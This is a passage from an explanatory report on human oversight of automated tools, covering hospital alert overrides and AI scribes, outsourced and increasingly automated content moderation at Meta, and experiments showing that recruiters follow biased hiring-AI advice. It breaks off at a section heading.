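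Other analyses of the same survey give higher figures. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of hospitals evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy, and 71% evaluated most or all of them. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports 70.7%, almost the same as the second figure.

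The remaining gap between 71% and 65.6% seems to come mainly from which hospitals the researchers counted. Chang and colleagues calculated 71% from 1,587 hospitals whose models were built into the record system, excluding missing answers. Everson and colleagues calculated 65.6% from 1,752 hospitals, including some that used models only outside the record system. Both percentages correspond to between 1,100 and 1,150 hospitals, though this comparison is rough because both teams weighted the answers to represent the whole country.

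The 32.6% includes hospitals that had checked a few of their models and others that may not have known, so it is not the share that check nothing. In the analysis by Chang and colleagues, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" to the question about accuracy, which leaves about 3% that reported no accuracy check. But the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health software, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested a model, the nurses who use it probably don't either.

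Large hospitals, members of hospital groups and customers of the leading record vendor were more likely to report checks. Small independent hospitals have fewer analysts, although they need local testing just as much. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals held more than one group accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Sharing responsibility may help hospitals find more problems, or each group may leave the work to the others.

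Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. These hospitals would not know whom to ask for a change to the interface. Over the same period, however, the share of hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57%.

Even a hospital that does all three checks may learn little about its human oversight. A model can pass tests of accuracy and bias while clinicians ignore its correct alerts and follow its wrong ones. Monitoring after installation could reveal this, but the survey did not ask whether the monitoring covered staff decisions. Some hospitals test one part of their software in more depth through the Leapfrog Group's exercise with simulated prescriptions.

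### What clinicians do with the alerts

Clinicians override most drug warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites a study by Phansalkar and colleagues in which override rates for drug interaction warnings ranged from 49% to 96% between health systems, with a median of 87%. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes rates above 90% as a robust finding across health systems and record platforms.

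Override rates are much lower for some other alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians overrode 37% of them. The rate was 4% in emergency care, 52% in family and internal medicine and 57% in rheumatology, so responses to the same alert can vary widely depending on who receives it.

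The patient's history seems to have mattered even more. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and about 4% otherwise. Many may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug could take it again. That is not always safe, but it suggests that they were using information the alert did not use. The builder could let the software use such information. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) explores this approach for allergy warnings.

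The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts can show which overrides are sound. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of alerts about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts. The most common reason was that they planned to measure the blood pressure again, which is sensible if the first reading may be wrong. Others wrote that the alert disrupted their work or that another physician should deal with the problem. A hospital could respond to the last comment by sending the alert to someone else, if the software allows it.

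Some alerts go wrong because the designer assumed a different division of labour from the one clinicians follow. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that prompts clinicians to verify the medicines a patient was taking at home. Pharmacists and physicians share this task, but the alert fires if a physician opens the list before the pharmacist has finished. Once somebody notices the mismatch, it might help to retrain physicians to wait or to redesign the alert so that it accounts for the pharmacist's part in the process.

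*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* also describes a large academic hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted the new version more readily.

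### Contracts that make the clinician responsible

If an alert is badly designed and a patient is harmed, the contract may determine who pays. In 2009 Ross Koppel of the University of Pennsylvania and the software designer David Kreda argued that contracts and legal doctrine left makers of health software virtually "liability-free". Penn Medicine, the university's health system, summarised their article as saying that hospitals and clinicians were responsible even when they had scrupulously followed the vendor's instructions.

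A *hold harmless* clause is a customer's promise not to hold the vendor responsible for harm connected with the product. One justification for it is the *learned intermediary* doctrine, which comes from drug law. Under that doctrine, a manufacturer that has properly warned the doctor generally does not have to warn the patient, because the doctor has the expertise to weigh the risk. Applied to software, the doctrine treats clinicians as experts who stand between the program and the patient and can be expected to catch the program's mistakes.

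Koppel reported that vendors defend themselves by saying they cannot practise medicine, so clinicians should be accountable for identifying errors caused by faulty software. This argument has some merit, because a vendor never examines the patient and the hospital chooses many of the settings. Koppel and Kreda themselves accepted that vendors should not be held responsible for misuse or for medical circumstances that nobody could have known in advance.

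The defence is weakest where clinicians have no realistic way to see the error. Koppel and Kreda gave the example of software that confuses kilograms and pounds when it calculates a dose from a patient's weight. The screen may show a plausible dose, and a nurse would have to repeat the calculation to discover the fault. In another case, a program miscalculated the pressure inside patients' skulls. A trauma team caught the error, but the hospital would have been responsible for the harm if the team had missed it. Under these terms, as in the earlier example, the hospital bears all the harm and the vendor gains nothing by improving the interface.

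Koppel and Kreda also objected to clauses that stopped hospitals from telling others, including other customers with the same software, about faults. Federal rules under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 have since restricted such clauses for certified record systems. Hospitals can therefore share more about the faults they find, but vendors don't have to fix a fault just because a hospital has the right to report it.

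Vendors still use contract terms that leave the final judgement to clinicians. Writing mainly about Japan, Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* that such terms may not be enough to protect a vendor. The vendor probably also has a duty to explain the system's limits and risks, and may have to supply specific accuracy figures and a procedure for cases where the physician and the AI disagree. This is a legal interpretation, and courts have not yet settled the question.

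### Software that a clinician can review

US device law also gives weight to the clinician's ability to check a recommendation. Under the Cures Act, some decision support software does not count as a medical device and so does not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information about a patient or with general medical knowledge, such as treatment guidelines.
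- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It recommends that vendors satisfy the last one by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what data and logic it uses and how well it performed in validation. Clinicians should also be able to see when important data are missing. The FDA generally does not extend the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, where a clinician has little opportunity to review anything.

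The condition concerns what the software allows a clinician to do, so a vendor can satisfy it without knowing how a particular hospital works. Suppose a tool recommends a drug and shows the reasons on a page that takes three minutes to read. A pharmacist who receives ten such recommendations an hour would need half the hour to read the explanations. If the hospital's schedule allows only five minutes, the pharmacist can review the basis for one or two. The interface still makes it possible to review the rest independently, but the hospital hasn't provided enough staff time to do so. For software that does count as a device, the FDA may expect human factors validation, in which representative users try out the interface. These users need not be staff of the hospital that buys it.

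### AI scribes and the time to check them

The same gap appears with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. These tools have spread very quickly, and *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 73% of US hospitals used AI for this purpose in 2025. Among hospitals with any generative AI, 85% used tools from third-party developers and 61% from their record vendor. So one company's software often drafts the note, another company's record system stores it, and a hospital's clinician has to check it.

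*Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analyses 74 official documents that bear on scribes, 13 of which address them directly. The direct guidance treats checking by a clinician as the central safeguard. For example, the Australasian Institute of Digital Health requires the clinician to confirm that a note is "true, accurate, and complete". The documents rarely specify how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect that time. They also don't settle whether the clinician should compare the note with memory, a transcript or the recording. At two minutes per note, a doctor with 20 consultations a day would spend 40 minutes checking them, which could use up much of the time the scribe was supposed to save.

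The errors can be hard to spot because a fluent note with one missing "not" looks just like a correct one. Official documents warn of invented diagnoses, omitted treatment steps and reversals such as "does" for "does not". Testers in south-west England found errors in the summaries from every product they tried, and found that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their algorithms.

Guidance in Ontario gives the interface a larger role by saying that an AI scribe should mark unreviewed notes and block their disclosure until someone has reviewed them. This prevents an unread draft from passing as a finished record, but a hurried clinician can still approve a note without reading it properly. Ontario also tells healthcare organisations to be cautious if a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", since healthcare usually is one. They still have to do their own checks even if a vendor is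 on a government's approved list. In England, according to the testers' report, the organisation that deploys a product or the individual user is liable if the product does not comply with national standards.

Atiku selected the documents purposively and coded them alone, so the analysis describes official expectations rather than how clinics behave. Some hospitals may set aside time for review even without guidance that requires it. But where neither the vendor nor the hospital has to show that clinicians can catch a scribe's errors, clinicians are responsible for checks they may not have time to do.

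### When design and staffing worked together

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis tool developed at Johns Hopkins University, shows what closer coordination can achieve. Its alerts ask clinicians to record whether they suspect an infection, which makes responding part of the treatment process. Henry and colleagues reported in 2022 that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. In a companion study, Adams and colleagues examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

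The comparison was not randomised, so clinicians may have responded faster to clearer cases or on quieter wards, and adjustment cannot fully remove such differences. The developers also worked closely with the hospitals in their own university's health system, so they could adapt the tool to the staff in a way most customers of a commercial vendor cannot expect.

MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four systems in the study of Epic's second version, got good results with software it had bought. In a randomised trial published in 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues tested Epic's first sepsis model in its emergency department. For one group of patients, the record system displayed a warning to clinicians and notified a pharmacist in the department. The other group received standard care. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the warning group and 3.0 hours in the standard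 care group. Patients in the warning group also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks.

The same model had performed poorly at Michigan, but at MetroHealth a pharmacist also received the alert and could help get the drug to the patient. The trial included 598 patients at a single hospital. It tested the warning and the pharmacist's involvement together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also did not measure how often staff recognised a false alert, or whether they noticed patients with sepsis whom the model had missed.

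## What has happened with outsourced content moderation?

A social media company that outsources moderation builds the interface and hires contractors to supply the overseers. Barrett (2020) reported in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* that 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, the overwhelming majority of them employed by contractors. Users and automated systems flagged more than three million items a day on Facebook alone. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, conceded in 2018 that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. At three million reviews a day, that would be at least 300,000 mistakes a day.

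### One post, from flag to appeal

Facebook writes the rules and tries to make them so specific that moderators need little discretion. It also builds the review tool, ranks the queue and sets an accuracy goal. Contractors such as Accenture, Genpact and the Irish firm CPL Resources hire, train and supervise the moderators. Christopher Gray, who moderated for CPL, told Barrett his team leaders expected a decision every 30 to 60 seconds. Facebook said its contractors enforced no quotas and encouraged moderators to take as long as they needed.

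Suppose a user in Latvia quotes an ethnic slur to condemn it. A *classifier*, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, flags the post as hateful. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), covering the first half of 2025, the software may act on a post by itself or send it to a person. It ranks posts for human review by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule.

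The moderator's screen may highlight the slur and show a definition. In 2020, moderators who did not know a post's language relied on Facebook's translation software. This moderator overlooks the condemnation, deletes the post and picks a reason from a long menu. A quality auditor may then check the decision. The user can appeal to Meta and, if that fails, may be able to take the case to the company's Oversight Board or, under EU law, to an independent dispute body.

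The two organisations are in a position to see different errors along the way:

| Step | What can go wrong | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | The classifier misses a harmful post | Neither organisation, unless a user reports the post |
| Automated flag | The classifier flags a harmless post | The moderator, and the platform through the moderator's click |
| Ranking | An urgent post waits behind less urgent ones | The platform, which has the whole queue |
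| Display | A translation or highlight misleads the moderator | A moderator who knows the language, but cannot change the tool |
| Human decision | The moderator misreads the post or hurries | The contractor, if its auditors happen to check that decision |
| Quality audit | Moderator and auditor apply a bad rule in the same way | The user, since the audit records a correct decision |
| Appeal | A reviewer reverses the decision | The platform, and the contractor if the platform passes the result on |

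Errors can also pass from moderators to the software. Meta trains its classifiers on moderators' decisions, much as AI developers train chatbots on contractors' ratings. If moderators regularly delete posts that quote slurs to condemn them, the classifier may learn to delete such posts without human review. The platform's own tool would then repeat a mistake that began with a contractor's staff or with the translation they were reading.

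### What an audit score measures

Facebook generally set its moderation sites a goal of 98% accuracy, according to Barrett. At CPL, the contractor's own auditors rechecked moderators' decisions against Facebook's rules. They marked an error even if a moderator made the right decision but chose the wrong reason from the menu. Gray and another former moderator, Sean Burke, said CPL had let them go after their scores slipped to the mid-90s.

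Such a score measures how often two people agree when they apply the same rules on the same screen. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 decisions and disagrees with 20, giving a score of 98%. In another 50 cases, both people followed a badly written rule and agreed to remove posts that should have stayed up. If the auditor was right about the 20, only 930 decisions, or 93%, were sound. A moderator who noticed the problem and left those 50 posts up would have scored 93% and might have lost the job.

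In 2016 Facebook removed a famous war photograph, taken in 1972, of a naked nine-year-old Vietnamese girl running from an explosion. The removal was consistent with the company's rules on nudity and child exploitation, so an audit based on those rules could easily have passed it. Facebook restored the picture after a public outcry and created an exception for newsworthy content.

Even as a measure of agreement, the score can be unreliable. Gray deleted an image of a baby lying limp under an adult's foot because he thought it showed a violent death. The auditor saw too little evidence that the baby was dead, marked the decision as wrong and restored the image. Clifford Jeudy, who moderated for the contractor Cognizant in Florida, estimated that he got two-thirds of his supposed errors overturned by disputing them. At that rate, a moderator marked wrong on six of 100 decisions could raise his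 score from 94% to 98%.

Chance also matters if the sample is small. Suppose an auditor checks 50 decisions a week, so that two errors put a moderator below the 98% target. A moderator who agrees with the auditor 98% of the time in the long run would still miss the target in about 26% of weeks, while one who agrees only 95% of the time would meet it in about 28%. A contractor that dismissed people over one bad week would lose many of its better moderators.

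Meta says it now regularly audits random samples of decisions by reviewers and algorithms, and compares them with its expectations for policy enforcement. Random sampling gives a fairer picture of how consistently people apply the rules. The audits cannot reveal mistakes in the expectations themselves, and because they sample only past decisions, they miss every harmful post that nobody flagged.

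### Life at the contractors

Barrett also collected evidence that working conditions at some contractors made careful review difficult. Bloomberg News had interviewed moderators at an Accenture site in Texas, many of whom tried to give the work as little attention as possible by listening to music or streaming films. A former moderator at Cognizant's Tampa site described loud arguments over audit scores and occasional fist fights. The Verge, a technology magazine, reported that an auditor at Cognizant's Phoenix site had started bringing a gun to work after colleagues threatened him. Cognizant said that it investigated all complaints of violence thoroughly. The company announced in October 2019 that it would leave the content moderation business.

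The work can also harm moderators. Accenture asked them to sign a form acknowledging that the content could lead to post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit covering more than 10,000 current and former US moderators. Facebook had built optional controls that blur images, turn them grey or mute the sound, while the contractors provided breaks and counselling. Moderators need both kinds of protection, but several told Barrett that the counselling did not deal with what they had seen.

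These accounts are limited as evidence. Facebook turned down Barrett's requests to visit its moderation sites, so he relied on former moderators, some of whom were suing or considering it. Barrett also filed an affidavit at the request of the plaintiffs' lawyers in a Kenyan case against Facebook, according to an editor's note to his later essay, *It's Past Time to Take Social Media Content Moderation In-House*.

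### The case for outsourcing

Facebook gave Barrett several reasons for using contractors. Arun Chandra, the vice president in charge, said that large companies routinely outsource work outside their core expertise. Contractors also let Facebook hire people who speak dozens of languages and cover nearly every time zone. When political turmoil in Hong Kong and Iran led to more reports of hate speech and misinformation, the contractors could quickly move staff to those subjects. Chandra said that many contractors' sites were better than Facebook's own offices, and that moderators often told him they were proud of the work. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early rules, said cost was another reason.

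Barrett replied that Facebook could hire its own employees around the world and could afford to. He saw a lack of local expertise as one of the worst results of outsourcing. During the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar, at most a few moderators spoke Burmese, and they worked for contractors outside the country. Facebook later arranged for more than 100 to be hired. But the shortage may have had more to do with how many Burmese speakers Facebook was willing to pay for than with who employed them. An in-house team of the same size would also have missed most of the hateful posts.

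Valera Zaicev, who reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics for CPL, offers the closest thing to a direct comparison because he worked in both companies' buildings. He spent his first year in Facebook's Dublin building, where his target was 60 to 80 posts a day, or six to eight minutes each over an eight-hour shift, and he could ask Facebook's experts on the region for help. CPL then moved him to its own building about two miles away, where the target was 350 posts a day, or about 82 seconds each. He said his new supervisors did not know the region's slurs or terrorist organisations.

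Zaicev's experience suggests that moderators do better work when they have enough time and can talk to people who know the subject. A contractor could provide both if its client paid for them. His experience does not show that in-house staff are better, because he had the same employer in both buildings. This is also one man's account, and several conditions changed at once.

When the pandemic sent moderators home in March 2020, Facebook gave its full-time employees the most sensitive material, including posts about suicide and child exploitation. Barrett took this as a sign that Zuckerberg trusted employees more. But Facebook also feared privacy and security breaches if contractors' staff worked from home, so the decision does not show that employees were more accurate.

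### Who controls the work? The Kenyan cases

Chandra told Barrett, "We don't drive the day-to-day activities of the reviewers." Two lawsuits in Kenya test how far that separation protects the client. Both concern moderators in Nairobi who worked on Facebook content for the contractor Sama.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, brought the first case against Meta and Sama in 2022. He alleges poor working conditions and irregular pay, and says he lost his job for trying to form a union. About 185 moderators brought the second case in March 2023, after Sama dismissed them. They say that Majorel, the contractor that took over the work, blacklisted them. According to the Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, they are seeking $1.6 billion.

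Meta argued that it had no activities in Kenya and did not directly employ the moderators, according to The Standard's *Court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*. A Kenyan labour court nevertheless ruled in 2023 that both cases against Meta could go ahead. Settlement talks in the second case collapsed that October, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in September 2024. In February 2026 the labour court postponed rulings in both cases, delaying a trial, Capital News' *Kenya* (2026) reported.

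Up to that point the courts had decided that Meta could be sued in Kenya, but not whether it was responsible for how Sama treated its staff. Sama hired and dismissed the moderators, which supports Meta's position. But a client that supplies the rules and the software determines much of what a moderator does, and it can end hundreds of jobs by changing contractors. The courts' answer will matter for pay, dismissal and mental health, but it may not settle who is responsible when a tired moderator leaves a dangerous post online.

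### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report on their moderation every six months. They must state how many moderators they have for each official EU language and describe those moderators' qualifications, training and support. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, which applies to data from July 2025 on. Platforms must now count the moderators they employ separately from those they contract. A moderator qualifies as having sufficient expertise in a language only if they understand it at upper-intermediate level or better.

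The template has free-text fields for qualifications, training and support, each with a limit of 5,000 characters. Such descriptions can be very general, as in Meta's report for the first half of 2025, which predates the template. Meta describes "extensive training", which lasts several weeks for people who review allegedly illegal content. It also says that its contracts require vendors to provide high-quality support in areas such as pay and psychological care. Meta does not say in the report how many moderators pass their training, how long they stay or whether vendors keep to the contracts.

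The figures do not separate contractors' errors from tool errors. The template requires accuracy figures for automated systems, including how many of their removals were correct and how many violating posts they found, but no equivalent figures for human moderators. Platforms must also report how many decisions they reversed after complaints, but not whether a person or a program made the original decisions. Even reporting this would not fully separate the two kinds of error, because a bad translation may have led a moderator to the wrong decision.

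Meta's own figures show how hard it is to assign blame. In the first half of 2025 it removed 23.8 million ordinary posts (as opposed to advertisements and sales listings) from Facebook in the EU, 81% of them automatically. Users complained about 2.25 million removals, and Meta restored 786,000 posts, equal to 35% of the complaints. The rate varied greatly by type of content:

| Reason for removal | Removed automatically | Posts restored per 100 complaints |
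|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55 |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16 |

Meta restored more posts per complaint in the categories where software did most of the removing, but this may not mean that the software was the main problem. Users choose which removals to appeal, and some of the restored posts relate to complaints from an earlier period. Nudity may also be easier to judge on a second look than an insult. The low restoration rate for hateful conduct could mean that the original decisions were good, or that the people handling appeals made the same mistakes as the first reviewers.

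The independent dispute bodies that the DSA provides for disagreed with Meta more often. They sent Meta 491 decisions about Facebook in those six months, and 295 (60%) went against the company. Meta implemented the outcome in 32% of disputes. People who take a case that far probably have stronger complaints than most, so 60% is not an estimate of Meta's overall error rate. Across all platforms, users have appealed 165 million decisions since the DSA took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission.

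Appeals reveal errors only if users can find and use the appeal system, which the platform designs. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's mechanisms for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions did not comply with the DSA. The accounting firm KPMG compared audits under the DSA and found that content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions, with complaint handling among the main problems.

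### Small languages and large denominators

The reports do show how many reviewers cover each language. In the first half of 2025, Meta had 635 reviewers for German, three each for Latvian and Estonian, one for Maltese and none for Irish, across Facebook and Instagram. Latvia had about 370,000 Facebook users for each Latvian-language reviewer, while Germany and Austria together had about 58,000 for each German-language reviewer. Three people each working 40 hours a week can cover at most 120 of the week's 168 hours. Meta also had about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for content, such as nudity, that can generally be reviewed without knowing a particular language.

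Meta's reversal rate for automated decisions was not clearly lower in languages with more reviewers. Meta later restored 10.2% of the Latvian posts that its software had acted on, compared with 18.5% of the German ones and 23.1% of the Italian ones, although it had 343 Italian-language reviewers. A low rate may mean that the software works well in that language, that fewer users appeal, or that nobody who reads the language well is available to recognise the mistakes.

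A platform's error rate, like an overseer's, depends on which outputs are counted. Meta said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Particle News reports that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. On Facebook, mistaken removals came to at least 36.5 million posts that quarter.

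The common template has not yet made the platforms' data reliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports that used it, from eight large platforms, along with 630 million records of individual decisions in a public EU database. It found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness at every platform. The median delay between a decision and its appearance in the database was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. Some platforms' reports conflicted with their database records, which makes it risky to compare moderators across platforms.

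### Fewer moderators and more AI

Platforms have recently cut their number of moderators. According to Social Media Today, Meta reported about 7,700 moderators for the EU in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report, 23% fewer. Drecksler (2026) reports that TikTok had 3,738 in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024 but up 64 from the previous half-year.

Meta has said it will rely less on outside vendors as it introduces more advanced AI. In early tests, the new systems found twice as much content offering or seeking sex as human review teams did, and made over 60% fewer errors, according to a summary on daily.dev. People will still oversee high-risk decisions, such as appeals by users whose accounts Meta has disabled. Meta has already replaced about 50% of human moderation, according to the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns*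 (2026), which is an AI-generated summary of a news article rather than an official OECD finding. Meta aims to exceed 90% by late 2026.

The results so far are mixed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the rate of mistakes held steady in late 2025, except that wrongful removals more than doubled. According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok's automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. In the following six months, TikTok took down about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them automatically. If 2.4% of those automatic removals were wrong, TikTok made about 2.3 million mistakes.

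Automation can take over work that was repetitive and often traumatic, and it makes the platform directly responsible for more of the decisions. If software handles the obvious cases, the remaining moderators see mostly difficult ones, and a target of 30 to 60 seconds that was tight for a mixed queue becomes unrealistic. A contractor paid per decision would lose money by giving its staff the time they need, unless the client changed the contract.

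Fewer human reviewers may also make it harder to tell how well the software works. Meta checks samples of content to estimate *prevalence*, which is how often users see posts that break the rules. When the estimates rose for several categories in 2025, Meta attributed this to changes in reviewers' training and workflow that affected the measurement, according to Particle News. It has since started using AI to help measure prevalence as well as to enforce the rules. If both systems fail to recognise the same new slur, posts containing it will stay online and be left out of the prevalence estimate.

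## What has happened with hiring software?

Hiring software ranks applicants for recruiters by how well they match a job advertisement. As with decision support in hospitals, a vendor builds the tool and the customer supplies the overseers, in this case the employer's recruiters. But recruiters have fewer chances than nurses to learn from their mistakes. If a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert, the patient gets visibly worse, whereas a recruiter rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

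### From score to rejection

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. The software gives each a score out of 100 and lists them with the highest scores first. The employer has set a cut-off of 60, and the 250 people below it automatically receive a rejection email. The recruiter has time to read 40 of the other 150 applications, which leaves 360 of the 400 unread by any person. The recruiter then picks eight people to interview and rejects everyone else with one click.

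Removing the cut-off would make little difference. All 400 people would stay on the list, but the recruiter would still read only the top 40 applications, leaving the same 360 unread. The default sort order can therefore exclude people as effectively as an automatic rejection, but a person now appears to have made every decision. In a survey mentioned by the University of Washington (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. An employer whose recruiter clicks "reject all" on unread applications might well say the same.

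The vendor Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One of its features compares an applicant's CV with the job posting, another measures how well an application matches the vacancy, and a third finds past applicants who might suit a new vacancy. Workday says each customer switches on and configures these features. The table shows a typical division of control, though products differ in how much they let an employer change.

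| Step | Vendor decides | Employer decides | Who may go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | What data the model learns from and how it weighs them | Whether to use scores, and what the job posting asks for | Nobody yet |
| Sort order | The default order | Whether recruiters must also read applications from further down | People low on the list |
| Cut-off | Whether the software can reject people automatically | Where to set the cut-off, or whether to have one | Everyone below it |
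| Search of past applicants | Whom the tool finds | Whether recruiters also search for themselves | Past applicants the tool does not find |
| Final rejection | Whether one click can reject many people | Whether somebody must read an application first | People rejected in bulk |

An automatic rule can exclude a whole group of applicants before a recruiter sees their applications. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, alleged that a tutoring company's software automatically rejected older applicants, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). Recruiters who never see the rejected applications cannot catch such a rule by reading more carefully.

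### Do professionals resist discriminatory advice?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on how professionals respond to fair and discriminatory AI advice, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Germany and Italy to act as applicants for jobs and loans. They measured how well the applicants would do a job by having them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They measured how reliably the applicants would repay a loan by giving them money to invest and letting them decide how much of the proceeds to return.

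The researchers then trained AI models to predict these results. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. 460 of them decided on their own, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well.

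Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They followed neither very closely. Even when two applicants' overall grades were two points apart, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

The advice still affected which candidates participants chose. Participants without AI favoured women over men, those with the fair AI favoured neither, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences had about as much influence with AI as without it. A vendor can therefore improve the outcome by removing bias from its model, but the employer's staff may still act on their own biases.

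The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. To write that guidance, an employer would need to know how the vendor's model behaves. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which would often require combining the vendor's records with the employer's.

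A five-minute addition task is a poor substitute for a job, and recruiters usually choose from a long list rather than a pair. The generic hiring model was also more accurate than the fair one (91% against 85%), so participants had a financial reason to accept its discrimination. The researchers did not test the models on separate data, so both figures may be too high. In practice, few vendors would warn recruiters so plainly that a tool discriminates.

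### When nobody mentions the bias

People followed AI advice much more closely in a University of Washington experiment where researchers did not tell them the advice might be biased. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited online. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview.

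Two of the qualified candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. A fifth candidate was unqualified and was there partly to disguise the purpose of the study. All the candidates were men, and their names and membership of student and community groups indicated their race. Other people had rated the work histories beforehand so the researchers could use four of similar quality for each job.

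Participants made their first decision without AI. They then received neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The moderate bias in favour of white candidates matched what the researchers had measured in three real language models. Other participants saw the same degree of bias in the opposite direction. Since participants had to choose three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick more from one group than the other. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical model of how often participants picked more white candidates for well-paid jobs.

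| AI advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants picked more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even those who rated them as poor, so an employer cannot assume that a recruiter who distrusts a tool is ignoring it.

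Some participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between race and status, before seeing the CVs. They appeared to make less stereotypical choices, with shifts of about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result gives an employer considering this kind of training only weak evidence that it works.

The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the AI's advice to choose between them without ending up with a worse candidate. Recruiters might resist the advice more if the AI passed over a clearly stronger candidate. Most participants had little or no professional experience of recruitment, and the AI was simulated. The researchers excluded about 15% of the original decisions because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate, so the results describe people who were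 paying at least some attention. They excluded other decisions because the AI had recommended candidates at the wrong rates.

The two experiments differed in too many ways to show why people followed the AI much more closely in one of them. The European participants were professionals, chose between unequal applicants and knew about the bias. In both experiments, however, biased advice changed which applicants people chose, even though a person made every decision.

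### Recruiters who made the list fairer

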